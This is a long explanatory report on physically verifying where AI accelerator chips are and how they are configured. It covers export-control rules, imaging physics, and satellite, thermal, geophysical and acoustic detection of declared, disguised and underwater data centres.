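# Physical verification of where AI chips are and how they are configured

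## What has to be verified, and what limits an instrument that looks for it?

Physical verification of AI chips means inspecting computing hardware, imaging it or measuring what it emits to check claims about where it is, how much there is, what kind it is and how its parts connect. The chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors are the best-known kind. Export-control authorities, above all those of the United States, restrict who may receive advanced accelerators and need to know whether a shipment stayed where its licence allowed. If governments one day agreed to limit large AI projects, each would need to know whether the others were complying.

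The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the usual argument for monitoring hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing power requires large installations, can be counted and comes from very few factories. TSMC of Taiwan alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, by the brief's estimate.

A treaty would need more than an inventory of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into showing that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and showing that no undeclared uses exist. The second task requires accounting for the known data centres and ruling out both hidden ones and large scattered collections of chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and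 colleagues, 2025) also lists verifying where chips are separately from verifying what they compute, and counts both as unsolved.

### Five claims inside one declaration

Suppose a company or a state declares that a certain hall holds 5,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators in a certain arrangement, and that it has no others. The declaration contains five claims:

1. Absence: no undeclared facility exists.
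2. Count: the declared number of accelerators is present.
3. Model: each accelerator is of the declared model.
4. Wiring: the accelerators connect to one another as declared.
5. Continuity: nothing has changed since the last visit.

The declaration makes several claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. An inspector who walks through the hall and finds 625 servers, each with room for eight accelerators, has established the number of servers but not the chip model, since a chassis full of older chips looks the same from outside. The visit also provides no evidence about a second hall a hundred kilometres away. The count covers only that afternoon, and without some check on continuity it starts to go out of date when the inspector leaves.

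Unlike the other claims, absence concerns a whole territory, so no measurement at a declared site can establish it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. If factories record 100,000 accelerators and inspectors can locate 97,000, then 3,000 are missing, even if no one has found the building that holds them. They give several reasons: covert data centres may be hard to detect, the supply chain is narrow, chips are more closely tied than buildings to the activity a treaty would regulate, and advances in distributed training allow many separate sites to work as one. The last reason is the strongest, because it means a violation doesn't need one conspicuous building.

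Chip accounting has its own weakness, however, because its starting inventory may be incomplete. Accelerators that left the factory before anyone kept records, or that came from a factory outside the arrangement, do not show up as missing. Scher and Thiergart accept that the method depends on securing the supply chain against smuggling. Chip accounting can therefore show that there are no hidden chips only if the production record is complete.

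The model claim can be read weakly, to mean that the part is the product its label names, or strongly, to mean that its circuits match an agreed design and contain nothing extra. A picture cannot always confirm even the weak reading. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market with the same basic silicon as the H100 but slower links between accelerators, so the shape of the silicon does not distinguish the two. To check the strong reading, a scan of the chip's layout could be compared with the design files, but Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

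Wiring matters because accelerators must continually exchange large amounts of data during training, so the same chips are much worse for training when they are poorly connected. In one proposal that Scher and Thiergart find promising, a group of, for example, 128 accelerators would have fast internal links but only a very slow link to the outside. That link could carry the text that a finished model produces, but would be too slow for the updates that accelerators exchange in training. An inspector would have to confirm that the internal links are as declared and that there are no other fast links, so the wiring claim includes a small absence claim.

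### Who wants these checked, and what the law requires

No treaty in force caps AI computing or gives foreign inspectors a right to count chips. The existing rules are export controls, mostly American, that require a lot of paperwork but very little physical inspection.

The most recent American rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, and sets new licence requirements for chips that go to data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent,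 in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to the news site TechCrunch.

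Checking that one number involves several of the five claims. To know whether a site exceeds it, someone has to know how many accelerators serve the customer, which model they are, and how they are connected. Connections matter because the rule adds up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls of 500 H100s can fall under or over the threshold depending on how their owner has joined them. But the licence ultimately depends on who the customer is, which no instrument measures.

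The rule's summary lists licences, due diligence on customers and reporting, but not hardware inspection. The rule sets a reporting condition for American-owned recipients in five countries where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Lawyers' accounts differ on who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts a monthly duty on the recipients, while Morrison Foerster assigns the report to the exporter or whoever transfers the chips onward. In both accounts, the condition produces a declaration but no check that it is true. The Bureau has general powers to send officers to see whether an individual export is where it should be. But the rule also ended an arrangement that came closer to routine inspection. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it removes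 the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, under which approved operators accepted on-site reviews in return for receiving chips without individual licences.

A firmer duty may be coming. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected, through an industry group, that such tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Eastland also reported that Nvidia had announced it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to adopt software that can track the location of its processors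 for government audits.

Representative Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June version offered for the same defence bill, would give the department up to a year from enactment to impose the requirement. It accepts any of several mechanisms: periodic on-site audits or inventories, attestations by a reliable company that every chip is accounted for, timed signals between a chip and a trusted server, or anything else that demonstrates with "significant confidence" that the product has not gone to a forbidden destination. An on-site count would therefore satisfy the requirement but would not be compulsory. The text also bars the department from using the section to mandate location checks that require physical changes to the hardware, and it leaves network switch chips out of its definition of a covered product. Because it omits those chips, it could support a check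 of count and location but hardly one of wiring.

Other governments may also require declarations. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. An inspector could at least compare the two figures. Across the American rule, the pending Act and the Malaysian plan, count is the claim that comes closest to carrying a legal duty of verification. Export authorities treat absence as a smuggling problem, which they pursue through customs records and investigations.

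### Cooperative and uncooperative inspection

How an inspector can check the five claims depends heavily on whether the inspected party grants access. In a cooperative inspection, the inspector may enter the hall, bring an instrument close to the hardware, perhaps have a server switched off and opened, and compare it with a reference unit. In an uncooperative inspection, the inspector can use only what is detectable from outside, such as the building's appearance, heat, power supply and radio emissions.

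A state that cooperates in this sense grants access, but it may still be dishonest. It could admit inspectors to every declared hall and still be cheating in one of them, or in an undeclared one. The report by Scher and Thiergart assumes well-resourced states that try to subvert the checks, yet it still relies on visits in which inspectors count chips and install cameras so that declared chips stay put. It generally finds that more access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. That seems right given the physics described below, because nearly every obstacle to an instrument is either distance or a sheet of metal, and inspectors can get past both with the owner's permission.

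The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a tension between transparency and security, which is greatest where basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal something strategically sensitive. An owner may let inspectors count servers but refuse a detailed image of the boards inside them. Inspections therefore often have to be designed for partial access, and a method that answers one question with the server closed may be more useful than an otherwise better method that requires opening it.

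A search for hidden sites has to start without the owners' permission. Baker and colleagues base their scheme on devices attached to known chips and on people (whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence), and they treat satellite images as one of the less robust supplements. Their judgement is about large-scale computing and confidential treaties, so images may still be useful for narrower questions.

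### The server as a physical object

An eight-accelerator server of the H100 generation, such as Nvidia's DGX H100, is a useful running example for judging the instruments. The description starts inside the server.

The main piece of silicon in each accelerator, the logic die, has an area of 814 square millimetres, equivalent to a square just under 3 cm on a side. It carries about 80 billion transistors, which repeat at a spacing of roughly 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) beneath more than a dozen layers of fine copper wiring. Five working memory stacks sit beside the die, each about a centimetre across and less than a millimetre tall. Each stack consists of several thin memory chips on top of one another, with copper connections a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide running vertically through them. A sixth position holds an inert spacer that gives the assembly an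 even surface, so an inspector who counts memory stacks by their outlines could count six instead of five.

The die and stacks sit on a thin silicon base, which sits on a board-like substrate with its own copper layers. The whole assembly is called the package. The transistors face down, towards the substrate, so the top of the package is the plain back of the silicon, nearly a millimetre thick. An H100 in this form can use up to 700 watts, so a large metal heat sink presses on the package to carry the heat into moving air. An instrument above the package therefore has to measure through the heat sink before the silicon. The calculations below treat the metal in the path as 10 mm of solid copper, though real heat sinks vary and have dense bases and fins with air between them.

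Eight such modules share a board with four switch chips, which let every accelerator exchange data with every other. The server's steel case also holds two ordinary processors, network adapters, fans and power supplies. Nvidia's specification lists the server as 356 mm high, 482 mm wide and 897 mm deep, weighing about 130 kg and drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts. Four of these servers make a fairly full air-cooled rack, a cabinet about 0.6 m wide and 2 m tall. Cables join the racks, and the building adds cooling machinery, transformers, walls and a roof.

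Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 is a whole rack that works as one machine. Eighteen shallow trays hold 72 accelerator packages, nine more trays hold the switches, and a bundle of more than 5,000 copper cables at the back connects them. The rack draws around 120 kilowatts. Its successor, Vera Rubin, which Nvidia now sells, is also a liquid-cooled rack of 72 packages. Liquid cooling replaces the tall heat sink with a cold plate, a flat metal block with coolant flowing through it. This leaves less metal in the path but adds water, which strongly absorbs infrared and terahertz radiation.

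Since the change, an inspector who estimates total TPP from a rack count or an electricity meter also needs to know the rack model, or the estimate will be wrong by a large factor. About 94 of the example servers reach the American threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, filling about two dozen racks and drawing just under a megawatt at full load. A GB200 package scores about 40,000 TPP, so a little over four NVL72 racks reach the same threshold on about half the power. However, the rack-scale design fixes most of the internal wiring at the factory, so once an inspector has established the rack model, the wiring left to verify is mostly the cables between racks.

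### Resolution: how small a thing an instrument can separate

Resolution is the smallest separation at which an instrument shows two features as two. Its basic limit comes from the wave nature of radiation.

Picture a comb of parallel lines at a spacing d, and a wave of wavelength λ that strikes it head on. Part of the wave goes straight through. Part leaves sideways at an angle θ, where sin θ = λ/d. The information about the spacing is in those sideways beams, and a lens that collects only the straight beam forms an even grey patch. Finer lines throw the beams out wider, so recording them takes a lens that accepts a wider cone. The numerical aperture, NA, measures that cone: in air it is the sine of half the cone's angle. If the illumination comes in at a slant, the direct beam can enter at one edge of the lens and a sideways beam at the opposite edge, which doubles the angle available between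 them. The result is the diffraction limit:

d = λ / (2 × NA)

Terahertz waves lie between microwaves and infrared light. At 1 terahertz (10¹² cycles per second), the wavelength is 0.30 mm. With a numerical aperture of 0.5, the smallest resolvable detail is d = 0.30 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.30 mm. That is fine enough to show the outline of a centimetre-wide memory stack, but far too coarse to show the copper connections inside it.

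A numerical aperture of 0.5 also restricts how far the lens can be from the target. It corresponds to a half-angle of 30 degrees, so the lens has to be about 1.15 times as wide as its distance from the target. This is easy at 10 cm from a circuit board but impossible from far away. For an aperture of diameter D at a large distance L, the resolution limit becomes approximately λL/D. A 1-metre mirror at an altitude of 500 km could at best separate points 25 cm apart in green light, or 5 m apart in thermal infrared, which has a wavelength twenty times longer. A satellite with such a mirror could therefore see cooling equipment on a roof, but it could not make out an accelerator inside the building even if nothing blocked the view.

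Diffraction limits the finest detail an instrument can resolve, but other factors often limit resolution sooner. X-rays with a photon energy of 100 keV (thousand electronvolts) have a wavelength of about 0.012 nanometres, which is smaller than an atom. In practice, the size of the spot that emits the rays, the size of the detector's pixels and the geometry between them limit the resolution of an X-ray image. The diffraction limit also applies only when the instrument is at least a few wavelengths from the object. A probe that almost touches a surface can resolve finer detail, but only at that surface.

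### Penetration: what gets through the case

Metal stops most electromagnetic waves because its free electrons move in response to the wave and cancel it. Most of the wave reflects. The part that enters shrinks exponentially, and the skin depth δ is the depth at which its amplitude has fallen to about 37% of the value at the surface:

δ = √( ρ / (π f μ) )

Here ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the wave's frequency and μ is the metal's magnetic permeability, which for copper is almost the same as that of empty space. With ρ = 1.72 × 10⁻⁸ ohm-metres, f = 10¹² hertz and μ = 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, the skin depth is 66 nanometres.

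A common copper layer in a circuit board is 35 micrometres thick, or about 530 skin depths for a terahertz wave. Only e⁻⁵³⁰ of the wave's amplitude, or about 10⁻²³⁰, remains on the far side, so no stronger source or better detector could produce a terahertz image through continuous metal. Terahertz waves can pass through gaps, vents and plastics, which is why people study terahertz imaging of electronics.

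Lower-frequency waves penetrate deeper, but the depth grows only as the square root of the wavelength. At the 50 hertz of a mains supply, the skin depth in copper is about 9 mm, so slow magnetic fields from power equipment pass through a thin copper sheet. An inspector with a coil near the case can measure such a field and estimate a current from it, but can't focus the field into a picture of what lies inside, because its wavelength is 6,000 km. The central difficulty with metal enclosures is that, below the frequency of light, waves long enough to get through are far too long to resolve anything.

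X-rays escape it because they oscillate too fast for the free electrons to follow. Single atoms absorb or scatter individual photons instead, and each further layer removes the same fraction of those that remain:

I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity that enters, I is the intensity that leaves without interacting, x is the thickness, and μ is now the attenuation coefficient, not the permeability above. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tabulates the coefficient divided by density. At 100 keV, this is 0.372 cm²/g for iron, a good approximation for steel, and 0.458 cm²/g for copper.

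For 1 mm of steel with a density of 7.87 g/cm³, μx = 0.372 × 7.87 × 0.1 = 0.29, and e^(−0.29) is about 0.75, so three quarters of the rays pass and the server's case is only a minor obstacle. For 10 mm of copper at 8.96 g/cm³, μx = 0.458 × 8.96 × 1 = 4.1, and only 1.6% pass. Doubling the energy to 200 keV lowers the coefficients to 0.146 for steel and 0.156 for copper, and raises the transmitted shares to 89% and 25%. About a fifth of the 200 keV rays would pass through both walls of the case and the copper together. A loaded server contains much more material than that, and the rays must cross all of it.

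### Contrast: whether the part differs from what surrounds it

Radiation can pass through an object without revealing the part of interest, if that part affects the radiation in the same way as its surroundings. An accelerator's logic die, its main piece of silicon, is hard to detect with X-rays. Silicon is a light element, so at 100 keV a die 0.775 mm thick removes only about 3% of the rays, as much as 0.08 mm of copper does. Behind a 10 mm copper block, a variation of less than 1% in the block's thickness would therefore look the same as the presence or absence of the die.

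Noise makes the dip harder to detect, because X-rays arrive at random and a pixel that records N photons fluctuates by about √N. For a 3% dip to be five times larger than that fluctuation, the pixel must record roughly 23,000 photons. If 1.6% get through the copper, about 1.4 million must be sent towards each pixel. This is feasible with enough exposure time, but a longer exposure doesn't correct for the uneven copper. A reference image of a known server helps with that, as do views from many angles, which let a computer work out the depth at which X-rays were absorbed. Using a reference image again depends on access, because the inspector needs a genuine server to compare with.

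Contrast can also depend on what the hardware is doing. A thermal camera records differences in temperature, so a working accelerator stands out from its surroundings, but one that has been idle for hours may look the same as a block of metal. In that case, a cold reading doesn't help establish how many accelerators are present.

The table below lists typical feature sizes and the radiation that could resolve them. It assumes an aperture of 0.5, at which the longest usable wavelength equals the size of the feature. The instrument is in orbit only for the building. Radiation with a short enough wavelength to resolve a feature may still be blocked before it gets there. Infrared light, for example, can easily resolve a memory stack, but a thin sheet of copper stops it completely.

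| Feature | Typical size | Radiation short enough to resolve it | Materials in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring transistors | 50 nm apart | Extreme ultraviolet, X-rays | Heat sink or cold plate; silicon from above, copper wiring from below |
| Vertical connection in a memory stack | 5–10 µm wide | Infrared up to 5–10 µm, visible light, X-rays | Heat sink or cold plate; layers of silicon and metal |
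| Solder contacts under a memory stack | 55 µm apart | Terahertz waves above about 5.5 THz, infrared, X-rays | The stack above; silicon base and copper layers below |
| Memory stack | 10 mm across | Millimetre waves above 30 GHz, terahertz, infrared, X-rays | Heat sink, or cold plate and coolant; steel case |
| Logic die | 28 mm across | Microwaves above about 11 GHz and everything shorter | Heat sink, or cold plate and coolant; steel case |
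| Eight-accelerator server | 0.36 × 0.48 × 0.90 m | Visible light, infrared, microwaves | Rack doors, neighbouring servers |
| Rack | 0.6 m wide, 2 m tall | Visible light, infrared, microwaves | Walls and roof |
| Data-centre building | 100 m or more | Visible light and thermal infrared from orbit | Cloud; soil or rock if underground |

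## Can an undeclared facility be found from outside?

Satellites cannot see inside data centres, so searching for undeclared accelerators from outside means looking for the buildings that house them. This works only if a hall full of accelerators looks, radiates, sounds or draws electricity differently from other halls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. Satellites are the standard example because they can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft, ground sensors and electricity records usually require somebody's cooperation.

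### What a satellite image shows

According to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), identifying the main parts of a large site in optical satellite images requires a resolution of 50 cm per pixel or better. Separating the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires better than 30 cm. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so a single set covering a country the size of Spain would cost at least about $7.5 million. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at 10 m, which is enough to show land clearing and new buildings.

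Warehouses and factories also have large, pale, flat roofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public catalogue of AI data centres, explains in its *Methodology* how its analysts tell the difference. They look for cooling equipment (rectangular units with fans on top), a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. They also use the cooling equipment to estimate the data centre's size, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses leaves the building as heat. They count the units and their fans, measure the fans, and convert the result into a cooling capacity using specifications for hundreds of commercial products.

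A count of seven cooling towers with two 5.5 m fans each at Google's site in Omaha gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Most estimates are less accurate. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres could instead be overlooked, because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings, so a large facility can lack the main visual signature just because of its ordinary design.

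In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites whose computing equipment could draw a total of 15.1 GW. It estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The catalogue is poor evidence that satellites can find hidden sites, because Epoch AI mostly learns of its candidates from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases. For example, its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings they found with a known Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts looking for an undeclared facility would have no such announcement to start from. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visual display of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites it shows are Chinese, and attributes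 this to the limits of open sources. Coverage is therefore thin in one of the countries that an agreement would most need to include.

FAS similarly concludes from its own cases that satellite images are good for tracking construction at a known site, but not for finding sites from scratch or monitoring operations. In one case, Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete at a 100 MW data centre it is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Construction changes a wide area of land over many months, so an analyst has many chances to notice it, but after completion the only visible changes may be parked cars.

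### How the signature weakens with size

A violation may require only a much smaller site than those in the catalogue. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine what remains visible as a facility shrinks from 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100) to 1,000 and then to 100. They estimate that each H100-equivalent needs roughly 1 kW of power, and compare the cooling equipment each facility would need with the equipment on ordinary American buildings.

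| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible outside | How common that equipment is on US commercial buildings | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling-tower arrays or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers on 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², and on 3% of the rest | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of the floor space | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
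| 100 | 100 kW | Outdoor condensers beside a 12 m container | Packaged air conditioning on 43% of buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of the three facilities fits in a building of about 2,000 m², and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of cooling towers beside such a small building is anomalous. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a 1 MW facility uses air-cooled chillers instead, which are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. Nothing outside a 100 kW facility distinguishes it from any other air-conditioned building.

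The percentages alone support the first step less than they seem to. About 3% of the smaller buildings have cooling towers and 3% of all buildings have central chillers, yet Koopmanschap and Barten treat the towers as suspicious and the chillers as unremarkable. The difference is the size of the equipment, since a 10 MW load needs tall arrays on the ground, while an ordinary small building has a compact unit on its roof. An analyst therefore has to judge how much cooling a building has for its size. In a country with a million commercial buildings, 3% would still be 30,000 candidates.

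The measured evidence for a limit near 10 MW comes from a data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, whose results Koopmanschap and Barten report. In his sample, the classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Clymer identifies the smallest in his notes as a small university cluster.

This sample is small for drawing a boundary. The classifier missed all four sites below 10 MW, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true boundary could lie anywhere in that range. The classifier may also have some ability to recognise small sites, since one that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. It found every site above 10 MW, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many there were. If there were 20, a classifier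 that detects only 86% of such sites would still find them all about 5% of the time.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't report its false-alarm rate either, although a countrywide search depends on that rate being low. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings, checking 100,000 of them produces 1,000 false alarms, and someone must resolve each with better images or a visit. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The argument from cooling equipment is a separate and probably stronger reason to expect detection to decline somewhere between 10 MW and 1 MW.

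That range lies above the thresholds that some rules would use. The American export rule's threshold corresponds to just under a megawatt. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s fill two servers and draw about 20 kW. Because the satellite limit is on heat, more computing fits beneath it as chips become more efficient. Ten megawatts can power about 7,800 H100s in eight-accelerator servers, or GB200 racks equivalent to about 15,000 H100s.

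### Infrared, aerial images and electricity records

Thermal infrared cameras can show whether equipment is running, day or night, but their resolution from orbit is limited. The Landsat-8 satellite resolves 100 m in the thermal band, while SatVu's commercial HotSat-2 resolves 3.5 m at shorter, mid-wave infrared wavelengths (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*).

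Pixel size matters a lot when the heat source is small. A cooling unit 10 m square, with a surface 10 °C warmer than its surroundings, fills 1% of a 100 m pixel. It raises that pixel's average temperature by only about 0.1 °C, much less than the ordinary difference between a roof and a road. In an image with 3.5 m pixels, the same unit covers about eight pixels at nearly its full contrast. However, much of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, which shows up poorly in either image. An inspector also can't tell from a finer thermal image whether the warmth comes from accelerators, a cold store or a bakery.

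Aircraft and drones can resolve centimetres because they fly closer, and they can view a building from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a site has started up. FAS describes how an aerial photograph exposed a breach at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but opponents of the site commissioned a flight that showed 35 there in spring 2025. That flight was over a well-known site in a country with open airspace. A state can deny overflight, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states are also the actors most able to build large hidden facilities. Aerial cameras also show only the exterior of a building.

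A data centre's electricity use stays high and fairly flat, while most commercial buildings draw much less power at night, so an analyst with a utility's records can pick out flat loads of the right size. At 10 MW, the list would also include aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 100 kW, the list runs to millions of customers. The method needs the utility's cooperation, which a government suspected of hiding a facility could withhold, and it fails if the site generates its own power.

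Koopmanschap and Barten regard power records and images as independent channels that together narrow the search more than either does alone. The practical obstacles are independent, since a building with a disguised roof may still have a suspicious electricity account. But the signals are closely related because the power a facility uses leaves as heat, so both are weak in the same small facilities. On-site generation can strengthen the visual evidence while removing the electrical record, since generators have exhaust stacks and need fuel, as the turbines in Memphis did.

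### Disguised and underground buildings

The limits above all assume that the owner is not hiding the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when owners actively conceal facilities, an inspector cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to hide. They give no measured detection rate for concealed sites and say the question is under-investigated.

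The simplest way to hide a data centre is to put it in an ordinary industrial building. Teague and colleagues observe that equipment can reach such a building in normal shipments, that staff attract no notice, and that its construction has almost no distinctive signature. A working factory could also have cooling equipment, transformers and a steady electrical load, so instruments may detect the building without identifying it as a data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest that records from suppliers of specialised data-centre components could point to undeclared projects. For declared sites, they would borrow design information verification from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities against their declared designs. A similar check at a data centre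 could reveal a room that does not appear in the plans.

Rock overhead hides a facility from optical and infrared imaging, but the facility must still expel its heat. To carry away 10 MW in air that warms by 15 °C, a ventilation system must move about 550 cubic metres of air per second. An outlet for that much air would be conspicuous in an empty hillside, but it would be weak evidence at a large working mine, which moves comparable volumes.

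Geophysical instruments look for the cavity itself or the machines in it. Excavating 10,000 cubic metres, about the volume of a 2,000 m² hall with a 5 m ceiling, removes some 27,000 tonnes of rock, and the missing mass slightly reduces gravity at the surface. The reduction is:

Δg = G × M / z²

G is the gravitational constant, M the missing mass and z the distance to it. For a cavity 100 m down, Δg directly above it is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ m/s², or eighteen billionths of normal gravity. A good portable gravimeter resolves about 5 × 10⁻⁸ m/s², so a careful survey could just detect the cavity if nearby rock is uniform. At 500 m the signal is 25 times weaker, far below what the instrument can resolve. The surveyor therefore has to stand almost directly above the site, and a mine contains many legitimate cavities.

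Seismic sensors can pick up ground vibration from compressors and fans, but they too have to be nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore describe geophysical sensing as a tool for confirming a suspicion. They find it in only one of the eight proposals they compare, Scher and Thiergart's, and do not estimate the facility size at which it stops working. Damping the machinery would also weaken the vibration.

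### The underwater case

Teague and colleagues ask whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in sealed capsules on the seabed, where the water would cool them. Companies have already placed small data centres in such capsules. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan. The hidden cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, and at 2 MW per capsule it would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. The 2 MW figure is higher than the power of any underwater installation the researchers could independently verify.

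They estimate the warming of the water by dividing the heat among the water that flows past each second:

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × h)

In the least favourable case considered for concealment, a cluster 100 m wide releases 200 MW of heat into water that mixes to a depth of 10 m. Each cubic metre of water absorbs 4.0 million joules per degree of warming. A current of 0.17 m/s then limits the warming to 0.3 °C, which is about the size of natural variation in the steadier ocean basins. Coastal currents are usually faster, and at 0.5 m/s the warming falls to 0.1 °C. Even the widest cluster would cover only about nine Landsat pixels. HotSat-2 has finer pixels but lacks the pair of long-wave channels that scientists use to correct sea temperatures for water vapour in the air.

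In a lake with a flow of only 0.005 m/s, a 150 MW cluster would warm the surface by about 0.7 °C if the full 35 m of water mixed, and by about 2.4 °C if only the top 10 m did. Thermal images could therefore help to rule out undeclared clusters in lakes and sheltered inlets, but not on the open coast. The warm plume that researchers tracked for up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear power station is a poor guide to either case, because the plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and discharges its water at the surface.

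Sound travels further than heat. The transformers in the capsules vibrate at twice the mains frequency, producing a steady tone at 100 or 120 Hz. Teague and colleagues estimate the whole cluster's source level at 127 to 147 decibels on the underwater scale, at 1 m. They assume that a sensor needs about 75 decibels to pick out the tone from shipping noise, so the tone can lose 52 to 72 decibels and still be detected. In shallow water the loss is roughly 15 × log₁₀(r), with r in metres, which gives a detection range of 3 to 60 km.

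The paper's working figure is 5 to 20 km. Reducing the upper end is reasonable because the formula underestimates losses over long distances in shallow water. But the paper's reasons all point to shorter distances, so none justifies raising the lower end from 3 km to 5 km. A difference of 15 decibels changes the distance by a factor of ten, so the range will remain highly uncertain until someone measures a real capsule.

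With either figure, a sensor would have to be inside the suspected state's 22 km territorial sea to detect a cluster near the shore. The naval listening networks that follow submarines over hundreds of kilometres rely on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound efficiently, and capsules at 35 m lie far above it. Hearing the tone would not confirm a cluster either, because ships' generators, pumping stations and wind farms emit the same tone. A single offshore wind turbine, at about 156 decibels, is louder than the estimate for the entire cluster. An inspector would probably need to send a small underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm what was there, which is hard to do secretly near a state that is watching for intruders.

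Building the cluster is much easier to notice. The sealed hulls have to come from a shipyard that can make pressure vessels, and Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 yards worldwide would qualify. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle a power cable of the necessary size. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that has switched off its transponder, even at night or through cloud. Once the cable is in place, the satellites have nothing left to detect, so this check would miss a cable that a state laid before the agreement.

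Ships might have to return to an underwater site for maintenance. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If failures grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults do not need a technician, and spare hardware can compensate for some that do, but Teague and colleagues expect the rest to make a large training run very difficult. They judge underwater sites a less likely way to evade a treaty than underground or disguised ones, which technicians can walk into. This comparison is qualitative, since they did not model the alternatives in the same detail.

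### Is it more reliable to track the chips?

All of this supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for buildings, especially at small scale. Eight missing accelerators create the same discrepancy in a register whether they are in a cupboard or a huge hall. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly find no particular cluster size at which chip tracking stops working. They divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, controlling new ones and finding hidden ones. As the threshold falls, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible first.

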